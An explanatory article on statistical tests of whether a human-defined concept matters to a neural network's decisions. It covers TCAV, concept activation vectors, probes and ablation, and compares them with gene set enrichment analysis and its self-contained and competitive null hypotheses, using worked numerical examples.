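# Statistical tests of whether a human-defined concept matters to a model's decisions

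## What it means to say that a concept matters to a model

Concept-based interpretability is AI research that explains a neural network's outputs through properties people already have words for, such as stripes in a photograph or the truth of a statement. A researcher picks a concept, collects examples of it and tests whether it matters to what the network does. The test has to be statistical, because almost any collection of examples, even a meaningless one, has some measurable effect inside a large network. Biologists faced the same problem in the early 2000s, when they began testing whether expert-defined groups of genes were associated with a disease. Statisticians have argued ever since about what such tests show, and much of that argument also applies to neural networks.

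### Layers, activations and gradients

A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers. In an image classifier, the input is a grid of pixel values. The first layer turns those values into a new set of numbers, the next layer works on the result, and the last layer produces a score for each class, such as "zebra", "horse" or "fire engine". Practitioners call these scores logits, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer.

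A layer's activations are the numbers it computes for one input. A layer with 1,000 units produces 1,000 numbers per photograph, so an analyst can treat each photograph as a point in a space of 1,000 dimensions. Moving in one direction through that space changes all the numbers together in fixed proportions.

The gradient of the zebra score lists how fast the score changes as each activation increases. Suppose a layer has two units, the gradient is (2, −1) and the direction is (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying the matching entries and adding the products gives 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so a step of 0.01 in that direction raises the zebra score by about 0.004. Older methods took gradients with respect to pixels and produced heat maps of the image. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) objected that people do not think in pixels, and proposed taking the gradient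 along a direction that represents a concept.

To get such a direction for stripes, an analyst gathers photographs of striped things and some random photographs, runs both sets through the network, and fits a simple classifier that separates the two groups of activations. The direction from the random side to the striped side is the concept activation vector, or CAV. Stripes need not be one of the network's classes or a label in its training data. The sets can also be small. Kim and colleagues used 30 images per concept from a search engine and found that "arms" mattered more to the class "dumbbell" than the other concepts they tried.

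Researchers can also specify a concept with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few active components out of many thousands. Each component has its own direction, called a feature, and researchers can define a concept as a set of features that seem to respond to it.

### Chance and how to allow for it

Suppose an analyst uses striped photographs to measure how strongly stripes influence a model's "zebra" prediction, then repeats the calculation 19 times, each time replacing the striped photographs with a new batch of random ones. The null hypothesis, which the test tries to rule out, is that the striped photographs behave like one more random batch. If that is true, the 20 results are interchangeable, and the striped photographs have a one in 20 chance of producing the highest result. If they do produce the highest, the p-value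 is 0.05.

A p-value is the probability, under the null hypothesis, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. This is close to the American Statistical Association's informal definition, which The Molecular Ecologist's *A statement on p-values that approaches significance* (2016) quotes. A p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. That misreading is common enough that the Association warned against it in its list of principles, which appears in Retraction Watch's *We're using a common statistical test all wrong* (2016).

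A false positive occurs when a test rejects a null hypothesis that is true. Power is the chance that the test rejects one that is false. If stripes have a modest real effect and would rank first in six out of ten repetitions of this test, its power is 60%, so failing to reject the null hypothesis is only weak evidence that stripes have no effect.

Testing many concepts makes false positives more likely. With 20 irrelevant concepts, independent tests and a threshold of 0.05, the chance of at least one false positive, called the family-wise error rate, is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.0025. This makes the tests less able to detect concepts that do matter. It also requires at least 399 random batches, since 19 can never produce a p-value below 0.05. Subramanian, Tamayo and colleagues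 (2005), in *Gene set enrichment analysis*, report that controlling the family-wise error rate left many of their genomics applications with no significant results. They wanted hypotheses to follow up, so they instead controlled the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the reported findings.

Goeman and Bühlmann (2007), in *Analyzing gene expression data in terms of gene sets*, also stress that a p-value is a statement about hypothetical replications of an experiment, so its meaning depends on the sampling scheme. In the zebra example, only the choice of random photographs varies between replications, while the network and the zebras stay the same, so a p-value of 0.05 from that test is not evidence about a second network trained on the same data.

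### Five claims about stripes and zebras

The claim that "stripes matter to the zebra classifier" can mean at least five things. Researchers often treat these meanings as the same, but evidence for one may not be evidence for another.

*An analyst can read stripes from the activations.* The evidence is the accuracy of a simple classifier, usually called a linear probe, on photographs it was not fitted to. In the image classifier that Kim and colleagues examined, probes for colours did well at every layer, while probes for objects and people improved in the later ones. High accuracy can be misleading, because a probe on a language model can score well by memorising which words belong to which label. As *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains, researchers therefore compare the probe's accuracy with its accuracy on a control task in which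 the labels are random. Even a probe that passes this test shows only that the information is present, and the network may not use it.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could recover the count from the activations at the objects' positions, but replacing those activations with ones from elsewhere did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, replacing the activations at those positions did change the answer, even though probes recovered little about the count. Low probe accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a part of the network is irrelevant.

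Saying that stripes matter to a model can mean that its zebra score is sensitive to them. To test this, the analyst takes the gradient of the score along the stripe direction to see whether a small step that way raises the score. The TCAV score, from "Testing with CAVs", is the share of zebra photographs for which it does. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) treats probe accuracy as showing whether a network encodes a concept, and these sensitivities as showing whether the network uses it for a prediction. "Uses" overstates what the sensitivities show. Suppose the zebra score rises with stripiness and then levels off, and every zebra photograph is well past that point. A small step then changes nothing, so the measured sensitivity is zero, even though painting over the stripes would lower the score. A step can also raise the zebra score on every photograph but raise the horse score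 by just as much, in which case none of the model's answers change.

The sign of the sensitivity can also be unstable in practice. Schnoor and colleagues show that when a concept's true influence is close to zero, tiny changes in the estimated direction can flip the sign, and collecting more examples does not fix this. Analysts most need a stable answer for these borderline concepts.

*The zebra score is more sensitive to stripes than to comparable things.* In a space of 1,000 dimensions, almost no direction is exactly at right angles to the gradient, so nearly every direction has some effect on the score. Even a random batch of photographs yields a CAV, so a concept's effect needs to be compared with others. For example, Kim and colleagues found that the concept "dotted" got a high score for the class "zebra" at one layer, but their significance test rejected it.

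The meaning of such a result therefore depends on what counts as "comparable". *What does the Particle Transformer know about QCD?* (2026) examines a network that classifies sprays of particles from simulated collisions. A control that drew random directions evenly from the whole space was so easy to beat that up to 63% of ordinary SAE features passed it. Likewise, in the zebra example, beating random photographs is much easier than beating dots, mesh and other bold textures.

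*Stripes add something that correlated concepts do not.* Photographs of striped things may also have higher contrast, less colour or more animals than random photographs, and the classifier that produces the CAV will pick up whatever separates the two groups. For example, when Kim and colleagues used a CAV for "CEO" to sort pictures of stripes, the three closest matches were pinstripes. They also note that related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often give overlapping directions.

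Their answer was a relative CAV, which they fit by contrasting striped images with dotted and meshed ones instead of random ones. This removes what the textures have in common but does not control for black-and-white colouring. If the striped examples happen to be more black-and-white than the others, a network that responds only to colouring could still look sensitive to stripes. Supporting the claim that stripes matter to the network requires examples that differ only in stripes, or a statistical adjustment for the other differences.

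To show that a network's zebra decisions depend on stripes, an analyst has to change something and see whether the network's answer changes. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), CAVs and linear probes generally don't provide causal evidence about a concept's role unless researchers combine them with interventions such as steering or ablation (deleting a direction or component from the activations).

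Kim and colleagues checked their scores against an approximate ground truth. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each image, and varied how often the caption was wrong. They then tested the networks on images without captions. A network that kept its accuracy must have relied on the picture. For cabs, accuracy and the TCAV score for the picture were high in all four networks. For cucumbers, both rose as the captions became less reliable. These results are encouraging, but a caption is far easier to separate from a picture than stripes are from contrast.

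More recent work finds a wider gap between what a probe can decode from a model and what the model's answers depend on. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe for truth in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they had instructed to answer factual questions falsely. They ranked SAE features by how closely each aligned with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's True/False answer was to each. Two features were in the top 16 of both rankings. Ablating features that ranked high on both flipped 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed, compared with 6% for features that ranked high only on alignment with the probe and 1% for random features. When Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the gap narrowed to 12% against 8.5%, with random features still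 at 1%. Features that ranked high only on alignment with the probe therefore had some effect on the answers, though less than features that ranked high on both.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) measures the same gap for concepts given by SAE features. The study labelled each feature in two small language models with the next word it most favoured, and accepted the label if the feature favoured that word at more than four times its base rate. All 16 sham features failed this test. A harder test checked whether ablating the feature damaged prediction of that word more than prediction elsewhere. It did for 45% of the strongly associated features and 0.5% of controls matched for activity. Association was therefore evidence of dependence, but ablation did not support more than half of the labels. The ablation test may have lacked the power to detect dependence in some of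 these cases, since other features can carry the same information after one is removed.

### The same question about genes

A cell copies its active genes into RNA, and laboratories can measure the amount of RNA from thousands of genes at once. A typical study compares these expression levels in two groups, such as patients with a disease and healthy people. Testing genes one at a time often fails because the differences are small and the correction for thousands of tests is severe. Biologists therefore test gene sets, which are groups of genes that curators have linked by function, pathway or position on a chromosome. Subramanian and colleagues' first published catalogue contained 1,325 gene sets.

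Their usual example is type 2 diabetes. The genes for oxidative phosphorylation, the process by which cells get most of their usable energy, were on average only 20% less active in muscle samples from diabetics than in samples from healthy people. A fall of that size in a single gene might easily be noise, but the result for the whole set was statistically significant (p = 0.008). However, "matters" is as ambiguous here as it is in the zebra example. The result might mean that some genes in the set differ between the groups, or that genes in the set differ more than other genes do. Goeman and Bühlmann based their critique of the field on this distinction. A difference in expression alone also can't establish whether the reduced activity of these genes contributes to diabetes or results from it.

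The terms of the two fields correspond roughly as follows.

| Genomics | Neural networks | Zebra example |
|---|---|---|
| Gene | Feature or direction | A feature that responds to parallel lines |
| Expression level | Activation | How strongly it responds to one photograph |
| Gene set | Concept | Stripes |
| Patient | Input | One photograph |
| Disease status | Class score or decision | The "zebra" score |
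| Curator | Analyst | Whoever picks the striped examples |

Gene sets and concepts also share the difficulty that they can overlap. About 26% of annotated human genes take part in more than one biological activity, according to figures cited in *Gene Set Analysis* (Maleki, Ovens and colleagues, 2020), and a single feature may likewise belong to several concepts.

The comparison with patients fails in two ways. First, a network allows experiments that are impossible on a patient. An analyst can run the same photograph twice and get the same activations, delete a direction, retrain the network from a new random start, or scramble its weights. Scrambling the weights provides a control that patient studies lack, a network of the same shape without the learned computation. In the particle study, untrained and shuffled networks equalled or beat the trained network on two common signs of good features,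 which are how fully they reconstruct the activations and whether they replicate. Second, the order of events is clearer than in a tissue sample. A layer's activations are computed before the class score, so the score cannot have caused them, although something earlier in the network may still drive both.

The other difference is the test's input. A gene set is a list that curators fix in advance and, as Goeman and Bühlmann point out, without reference to the data under test. A concept defined by example images first has to be turned into a direction, which the analyst estimates from the activations of the network being tested. Another 30 striped photographs would give a somewhat different CAV, and each layer needs its own. Schnoor and colleagues put the variance of this estimate at roughly one over the number of examples, so it shrinks as examples are added, but a list of oxidative phosphorylation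 genes has no such error. A concept made of SAE features is much closer to a gene set, because an analyst can count its members and check them for correlation. Thirty photographs of stripes become a single direction, so findings about the number of genes in a set do not transfer to them directly.

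## How TCAV turns example images into a score and a p-value

Testing with CAVs (TCAV) is Kim and colleagues' procedure for computing a p-value from example images of a concept, such as thirty photographs of stripes. It combines the TCAV score with a significance test. Researchers have used at least two versions of that test, with different null hypotheses.

### From photographs to a direction

The analyst runs the concept images and the random images through the network and records one layer's activations for each image. A late layer of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, produces 100,352 numbers per image (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, *FastCAV*, 2025).

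Next, TCAV fits a linear classifier to the two groups of activations. In a layer with two units, the classifier's boundary is a straight line that separates the concept images from the random images. In larger layers, it is a hyperplane, the equivalent of a line in more dimensions. The CAV is the vector of length 1 that is perpendicular to the boundary and points towards the concept images. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, report that the original software fits a linear support vector machine by default, which looks for the boundary with the widest gap between the groups. The software also offers logistic regression, which models the probability that an image belongs to the concept set.

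When a layer has far more units than there are images, a hyperplane can almost always separate the two sets perfectly, even if both are random. Accuracy on held-out images is more informative, and *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) concentrated on CAVs that reached at least 90%.

### From a direction to a score

For each zebra photograph x, the analyst calculates a directional derivative, which is the rate at which the zebra score changes as the activations move along the CAV. Let f(x) be the photograph's activations, h the part of the network that turns activations into a zebra score, and v the CAV. The sensitivity is

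S(x) = lim(ε→0) [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] / ε = ∇h(f(x)) · v

The expression on the right is the same product of gradient and direction as in the earlier two-unit example. The TCAV score is then

TCAV = (number of zebra photographs with S(x) > 0) / (number of zebra photographs)

A TCAV score of 1 means that a small step along the CAV raises the zebra score on every photograph, and a score of 0 means that it raises it on none. Only the sign of each sensitivity counts, although Kim and colleagues note that an analyst could use a measure that includes the size. A TCAV score of 0.5 could mean that stripes have no consistent effect, or that they strongly raise the zebra score on close-ups and strongly lower it on distant herds.

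### A worked example with five zebras

Suppose a layer has two units. Three striped photographs have activations (4, 5), (6, 4) and (8, 3), and three random ones have (1, 1), (2, 0) and (0, −1). The closest striped and random activations are (4, 5) and (1, 1). The boundary with the widest gap is perpendicular to the line joining them, so the CAV points along their difference, (3, 4). Dividing this vector by its length, 5, gives (0.6, 0.8).

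Now suppose the analyst draws a new random batch, in which the photograph closest to the striped ones lies at (0, 2). The same reasoning gives a CAV of (0.8, 0.6). The table shows the sensitivities of five zebra photographs to each CAV.

| Zebra photograph | Gradient of the zebra score | Sensitivity, first random batch | Sensitivity, second random batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, −1) | 0.4 | 1.0 |
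| 2 | (1, 1) | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| 4 | (3, 0) | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| 5 | (1, −2) | −1.0 | −0.4 |

With the first batch, four of the five sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8. With the second batch, the score is 0.6 because photograph 3's sensitivity became negative. That sensitivity was small both times, but it counts as much toward the score as photograph 4's, which is about ten times larger.

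The gradients differ between zebra photographs only because the later layers of the network are non-linear. If nothing non-linear follows the chosen layer, every photograph has the same gradient, so the score for a single CAV is either 0 or 1. Nicolson and colleagues left such layers out of their analysis for this reason.

### Other ways to represent the concept

Researchers have since proposed simpler ways to find the direction. The difference of means, which Wenkmann and Garreau credit to Martin (2019), is the average activation of the concept images minus the average activation of the random images. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) proposes PatternCAV, which fits a regression that predicts each activation from the concept label. For yes-or-no labels, this also gives the difference of means. FastCAV uses the direction from the average activation of all the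 images to the average activation of the concept images. Schmalwasser and colleagues found it 46 times faster on average than a support vector machine.

When applied to the same images, these three methods give the same direction, and therefore the same TCAV score, because the average of all the images lies on the line between the two group averages. A support vector machine may give a different score. In the worked example, the difference of means for the first batch is (5, 4), or (0.78, 0.62) after scaling to length 1, and the score falls from 0.8 to 0.6 with the same images and network.

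Pahde and colleagues explain that the directions differ because a classifier is trained only to separate the groups. Its direction can therefore tilt away from the concept to avoid unrelated variation that would make the groups harder to separate. They tested this by adding artificial concepts, such as a printed timestamp, to images and measuring how the activations changed. The classifier's direction separated the groups better, but PatternCAV was closer to the actual change. High classifier accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee that the CAV points along the concept.

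Some concepts may not correspond to a single direction. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) replaces the flat boundary with a curved one that can enclose several clusters of concept images, and reports the share of a class's images that fall inside it. This score uses no derivative, so it indicates whether the network represents zebra photographs similarly to striped images, not whether adding stripes would change the zebra score.

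### Comparing stripes with dots

A relative CAV contrasts stripes with dots and mesh instead of with random images, so it points from those other textures towards stripes. Projecting an image's activations onto it shows whether the image is closer to stripes or to the other textures. Kim and colleagues used relative CAVs for many of their published results, including those for zebras and fire engines.

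A relative score can be high even when stripes don't raise the zebra score. If the analyst uses the difference of means, then before scaling, the sensitivity to "striped as opposed to dotted" is the sensitivity to stripes minus the sensitivity to dots, with both measured against the same random images. If a photograph's zebra score has a sensitivity of 0 to stripes and −0.3 to dots, the relative sensitivity is 0 − (−0.3) = 0.3. If stripes and dots raise the zebra score equally, the relative sensitivity is zero. Relative CAVs can show which of two textures favours the class more, but they are poorly suited to testing whether either one matters.

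The choice of contrast can also change what a CAV represents. Nicolson and colleagues studied a skin cancer classifier and fitted CAVs for medical features, using images without the feature as the contrast. The CAV for regular blood vessels was more similar to the one for irregular blood vessels than to any other, probably because the two shared the same contrast images. The pattern disappeared when random images were the contrast, but then the classifiers used to derive the CAVs had poor accuracy on the medical features. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of CAVs could produce meaningful scores.

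### The test against 0.5

Because any set of images yields a CAV, Kim and colleagues added a significance test. The analyst keeps the striped photographs fixed and fits the CAV many times, typically 500, each time against a different random batch. Every run gives its own TCAV score, and a meaningful concept should give consistent scores. A two-sided t-test then compares their average with 0.5:

t = (average score − 0.5) / (standard deviation of the scores / √number of runs)

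The null hypothesis is that the average score over all possible random batches is 0.5. The test is two-sided, so an average well below 0.5 also counts as significant, in which case the analyst concludes that stripes lower the zebra score.

Suppose five runs of the worked example give scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.8. The average is 0.72 and the standard deviation is 0.11, so t is about 4.5 and the p-value is about 0.011. Kim and colleagues also apply a Bonferroni correction with m = 2, which halves the threshold. If the threshold was 0.05, it becomes 0.025, and the result for stripes is still significant.

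The TCAV paper describes this correction as a further control on the false discovery rate, but it actually limits the family-wise error rate, and only for two tests. The plots for the class "golf ball" show three textures at ten layers of one network, which makes 30 hypotheses. A Bonferroni correction for all 30 would lower the threshold to about 0.0017. The plots also show scores only for CAVs that passed the test, with asterisks marking those left out.

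A t-test also assumes that the runs are independent, but they all use the same striped photographs. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) reports a false positive rate of 100% for the t-test.

### The test against random CAVs

Later researchers often use a different comparison. Nicolson and colleagues fit 30 CAVs per concept, each with the same concept images and a different random set. They also fit random CAVs by treating one random set as the "concept" and another as the contrast. They then compare the two groups of scores with Welch's t-test, a version of the t-test that does not assume that both groups have the same spread:

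t = (average concept score − average random score) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two groups, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of CAVs. Nicolson and colleagues count a concept as meaningful if the p-value is below 0.01. *Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)* (Posada-Moreno, Kreisköther and colleagues, 2023) also compares concept scores with scores from pairs of random sets. Both papers attribute this comparison to Kim and colleagues, whose own paper describes the test against 0.5.

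The null hypothesis is now that the concept's average score equals the average score of random CAVs. This can change the result even when random CAVs average close to 0.5. Suppose five random CAVs in the worked example score 0.2, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, averaging 0.48. Compared with these, the same five scores for stripes give a t of about 2.1 and a p-value of about 0.08, so stripes no longer pass. Welch's test adds uncertainty because it estimates the baseline from the random CAVs, whose scores vary widely, while the test against 0.5 treats the baseline as known exactly.

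The two hypotheses also differ in substance when random CAVs do not average 0.5. Random CAVs should average about 0.5 because swapping the two random sets in a pair reverses the CAV and the sign of every sensitivity, and Nicolson and colleagues found that they often do. But a sensitivity of exactly zero counts as "not positive" whichever way the CAV points, so if a fifth of the zebra photographs have a gradient of zero, random CAVs will average about 0.4. A meaningless concept that also averages 0.4 would then appear to lower the zebra score in the test against 0.5, while Welch's test would correctly find no difference. Nicolson and colleagues therefore recommend comparing a concept's score with the average of the random CAVs.

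Both hypotheses are about averages. Ranking one striped result among 19 random ones, as in the earlier zebra example, shows how unusual a single score is, but a t-test does not. With enough runs, a concept's average score can differ significantly from the random average even if many individual random CAVs score higher.

### What the caption experiment could show

In the caption experiment, a noise setting controlled how reliable the captions were. At 0, every picture of a cab was captioned "cab", while at 0.3, each caption had a 30% chance of being replaced by a random word, such as "rabbit". For each of the four networks, Kim and colleagues fitted two kinds of CAV, one from pictures of the class and one from captions with the surrounding pixels shuffled.

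The TCAV scores matched the networks' accuracy on images without captions, which is good evidence that the score can be used to distinguish strong from weak reliance on a concept.

The caption experiment is much weaker evidence about false positives, because testing for them requires a concept that the network definitely does not use. Captions at the highest noise setting come closest, since they carried no information about the class. But accuracy on images without captions shows only whether the network can classify the picture without one. It could still respond to a caption when there is one. To rule that out, Kim and colleagues would have had to change the captions, keep the pictures the same and check that the output did not change. Four networks are also too few to estimate how often a test gives the wrong result.

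They also compared TCAV with saliency maps, which are pixel heat maps. Fifty online workers looked at maps from two of the networks and rated how important the picture and the caption were. The workers were right 52% of the time, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. This result does not measure TCAV's error rate, because TCAV's scores did not depend on anyone's visual judgement.

Kim and colleagues also tested a network that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. One type of aneurysm had a fairly high TCAV score for grade 1, even though doctors associate it with more severe disease. The network also often mistook grade 1 for grade 2, as one would expect if it gave these aneurysms too much weight. But the researchers did not remove the aneurysms from the images to see whether the mistakes stopped.

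Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, followed up the caption experiment with a larger one. They pasted dogs into photographs of ten kinds of scene and trained ten networks to name the scene. In the first network's training data, dogs appeared only in bamboo forests, so a dog was enough to identify the scene. In the last network's data, dogs appeared in every kind of scene, so they didn't help identify it. Removing the dogs cut the first network's accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78%, but the last network's only from 95% to 93%. Of the methods Yang and Kim compared, TCAV most closely followed this decline in the dogs' importance from the first network to the last.

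Yang and Kim's design controls only relative importance, so they knew that dogs mattered more to one network than to another, but not that dogs had no effect on any of them. For each network, they took the dog's TCAV score and subtracted its score in the network trained with dogs in every scene. Dogs should matter least in that network, so a high score there would have been the clearest sign of a false positive, but the subtraction hides it. Their two measures of false positives don't apply to TCAV, because they require a separate explanation for each image and TCAV gives one score for a whole class. They also used the t-test to decide which layers to include, without testing how reliable it was. To measure its false positive rate, they would have needed to test many concepts with no influence on the network and count how many passed.

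## How gene set tests work and the two null hypotheses they test

Researchers can check how often a gene set test gives a significant result for a meaningless set by running it on many random sets of genes. In some studies, most of the random sets gave significant results. The calculations were correct, but the null hypothesis was that no gene in the set was associated with the disease. When a disease is associated with a large share of all genes, that hypothesis is false even for most random sets.

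### Over-representation analysis

Over-representation analysis was the most popular method when Goeman and Bühlmann surveyed the field. The analyst tests each gene separately, flags the genes that differ most between patients and healthy people, and counts how many flagged genes belong to the gene set. For example, a study might measure 10,000 genes and flag 500, eight of which belong to a set of 50.

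| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the set | 8 | 42 | 50 |
| Outside the set | 492 | 9,458 | 9,950 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Flagged genes make up 5% of the total, so a random set of 50 would contain 2.5 of them on average. The hypergeometric test, also called Fisher's exact test, gives the probability that a random set would contain eight or more. If C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, then

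P(8 or more) = Σ C(500, k) × C(9,500, 50 − k) / C(10,000, 50), summed from k = 8 to k = 50

The numerator is the number of sets of 50 that contain exactly k flagged genes, and the denominator is the number of all possible sets of 50. The p-value is about 0.003. It would have been 0.037 with six flagged genes and 0.10 with five.

The result depends on the cutoff for flagging a gene. A gene that falls just short of the cutoff counts the same as a gene that did not change, so the method can miss the effect of a disease that changes many genes slightly. When Subramanian and colleagues tried an overlap test of this kind on the diabetes data, the p-value for oxidative phosphorylation was 0.08. Their own method, which uses no cutoff, gave 0.008.

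### Gene set enrichment analysis

In gene set enrichment analysis (GSEA), the analyst ranks all the genes by the correlation between their expression and having a disease, from most positive to most negative. If a gene set is related to the disease, its genes should cluster near the top or bottom of the list.

To measure the clustering, the analyst goes down the list keeping a running sum, which starts at zero. Each gene in the set raises the sum in proportion to the size of its correlation, and each gene outside the set lowers it by a fixed amount. The steps are scaled so that all the rises add up to 1 and all the falls add up to 1. After i genes, the running sum is

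(Σ |r| over set genes so far) / (Σ |r| over all set genes) − (other genes so far) / (all other genes)

where r is a gene's correlation with the disease. The enrichment score is the running sum's furthest point from zero.

Suppose there are eight genes, and the three in the set rank first, third and sixth, with correlations of 0.8, 0.6 and −0.2. Their absolute values add up to 1.6, so these genes raise the running sum by 0.5, 0.375 and 0.125. Each of the other five lowers it by 0.2. The running sum goes through 0.5, 0.3, 0.675, 0.475, 0.275, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, and the enrichment score is its peak, 0.675. The two set genes at or before the peak form the "leading edge", which Subramanian and colleagues treat as the core of the set.

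An earlier version of GSEA used equal steps for all the genes in the set. It gave high scores to sets whose genes clustered in the middle of the list, where genes have little to do with the disease. One such set, related to immune cells, had a p-value of 0.023 under the old version and 0.54 under the new one.

To get a p-value, the analyst shuffles the labels "patient" and "healthy" among the people, ranks the genes again and recalculates the score. The analyst does this 1,000 times and keeps the shuffled scores that have the same sign as the real score. The p-value is the share of these that are at least as far from zero as the real score. Shuffling only the labels keeps each person's expression levels together, which preserves the correlations between genes.

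Shuffling labels requires enough people. Three patients and three healthy people can be labelled in only 20 ways, so the p-value can't fall below 0.05. For small studies, the software can instead assign genes to the sets at random. Subramanian and colleagues warn that this ignores correlations between genes and may produce false positives, but they consider it useful for generating hypotheses.

### Two questions about a gene set

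Shuffling genes and shuffling people test different null hypotheses, which *Discovering statistically significant pathways in expression profiling studies* (Tian, Greenberg and colleagues, 2005) calls Q1 and Q2. Shuffling genes tests Q1, that genes in the set show the same pattern of association with the disease as the other genes. Shuffling people tests Q2, that no gene in the set is associated with the disease.

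Two years later, Goeman and Bühlmann gave the two kinds of hypothesis the names that researchers now use. Their self-contained null is Q2. Their competitive null, which is close to Q1, is that genes in the set are no more often associated with the disease than genes outside it. Both hypotheses concern the genes that truly differ, which may not be the ones a study flags.

For both questions, Tian and colleagues scored each gene set by the average of its genes' t-statistics. They shuffled the t-statistics among the genes to test Q1, and the disease labels among the people to test Q2. They applied both tests to 926 gene sets in muscle samples from 13 healthy people and 13 people with dermatomyositis, an inflammatory muscle disease. At the same significance threshold, 272 sets were significant in the Q1 test and 829 in the Q2 test.

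The set of genes for ribosomes, the cell's protein factories, ranked first of the 926 on Q1 and 825th on Q2. Its average t-statistic was close to zero, so there was little sign that these genes were associated with the disease. But the average for all genes was well away from zero, and the ribosome genes stood out because they had changed less than the rest. Q1 tests only whether the set differs from the other genes, in either direction. Goeman and Bühlmann's competitive null is false only when genes in the set are associated with the disease more often than the other genes, so it would be true of a set like this.

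Tests of the two null hypotheses give similar results when the disease has little effect outside the set. In the over-representation example, suppose the analyst flagged every gene with a p-value below 0.05. By chance, 5% of unaffected genes would be flagged, or 500 out of 10,000, which matches the number flagged in the example. A self-contained test would then compare the eight flagged genes in the set with the 2.5 expected by chance. If the genes are independent, its p-value is about 0.003, the same as in the competitive test.

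### A data set on which the tests disagree

The following invented data set has seven genes, measured in four patients and four healthy people. Genes A, B and C form the set.

| Gene | In the set? | Patients | Healthy people | Difference in averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 6, 7, 8, 7 | 4, 3, 5, 4 | 3 |
| B | Yes | 9, 8, 8, 7 | 4, 5, 3, 4 | 4 |
| C | Yes | 10, 9, 8, 9 | 4, 4, 5, 3 | 5 |
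| D | No | 8, 9, 9, 10 | 5, 4, 3, 4 | 5 |
| E | No | 7, 9, 8, 8 | 3, 5, 4, 4 | 4 |
| F | No | 7, 6, 7, 8 | 5, 4, 4, 3 | 3 |
| G | No | 8, 8, 9, 7 | 4, 3, 4, 5 | 4 |

The set's score is its average difference, 4. There are 70 ways to label four of the eight people as patients. The real labels give the highest score because every patient has higher values than every healthy person. The self-contained test's p-value is therefore 1/70, or 0.014, and the analyst rejects the hypothesis that none of the three genes is associated with the disease.

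For the competitive test, the analyst compares the set with all 35 possible sets of three of the seven genes. Of these, 24, including the set itself, have an average difference of at least 4, so the p-value is 24/35, or 0.69. The four genes outside the set also have an average difference of 4. There is strong evidence that A, B and C are associated with the disease, but no evidence that they are more strongly associated than the others.

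Every other group of three genes would pass the self-contained test with the same p-value. *On Testing the Significance of Sets of Genes* (Efron and Tibshirani, 2007) demonstrates this on a larger scale with a simulation of 1,000 genes in 50 sets. Half the genes in every set had raised expression in the treatment group. All 50 sets looked significant in a test that shuffled the group labels, but none stood out from randomly drawn sets.

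### The case for the self-contained null

Goeman and Bühlmann recommend the self-contained null. They argue that it always has a clear biological meaning, which is that no gene in the set differs between the groups. The self-contained test also extends the test that biologists already use for single genes, so the two give the same answer when the set contains only one gene. A competitive test may give a different answer, because its result depends on how many genes outside the set changed.

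This dependence also reduces power. If a second disease process changes thousands of genes outside the set, a competitive test becomes less likely to find the set significant, even though nothing about the set has changed. Goeman and Bühlmann describe competitive testing as giving up some power to make a stronger claim. A self-contained test can also be applied to all the measured genes at once to check whether the data contain any signal, which is impossible with a competitive test because no genes would be left for comparison.

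They also argue from the design of the experiment. Someone who repeats a patient study recruits new patients and measures the same genes. Shuffling the labels imitates this, so a small p-value is evidence that the association would appear in new patients. Most competitive tests imitate a study that draws new genes for the same patients, which nobody carries out. These tests also usually treat genes as independent, so correlations within a set can produce false positives.

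These are good reasons to prefer a self-contained test when the question is whether a set contains any signal. They are weaker when the question is what makes the set special, because a valid and powerful test can still reject a hypothesis that nobody believed.

### The case for the competitive null

Goeman and Bühlmann acknowledge this problem, writing that the self-contained null may be false for every gene set in a comparison of cancerous and normal tissue. Rejecting it then provides little information about the particular process that a set represents. Tian and colleagues' muscle data are close to this case, since the self-contained test rejected the null for 90% of the sets.

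Venet, Dumont and Detours (2011) showed in *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome* how easily such a result can mislead. Cancer researchers often study a process in mice or cell cultures and compile a signature, a list of genes whose combined activity marks that process. They then show that the signature predicts how long patients survive and conclude that the process matters in human cancer. Venet and colleagues tested whether that conclusion follows.

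They used expression data and survival times from 295 breast cancer patients in the Netherlands. For each signature, they extracted the main pattern of variation among its genes, split the patients at the median and compared survival in the two halves. They began with three signatures that had no evident connection to cancer. One came from the blood cells of people who had laughed after a meal, another reflected where on the body skin cells were located, and the third came from the brains of mice that had been defeated by other mice. All three significantly predicted survival.

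Next, they tested 1,890 signatures from a collection covering many areas of biomedical research. Of these, 67% were significant at the 0.05 level. Because the collection might contain an unusual number of cancer genes, they replaced each signature with the same number of random genes. Of the random signatures, 77% were significant, and 30% had p-values below 0.00001.

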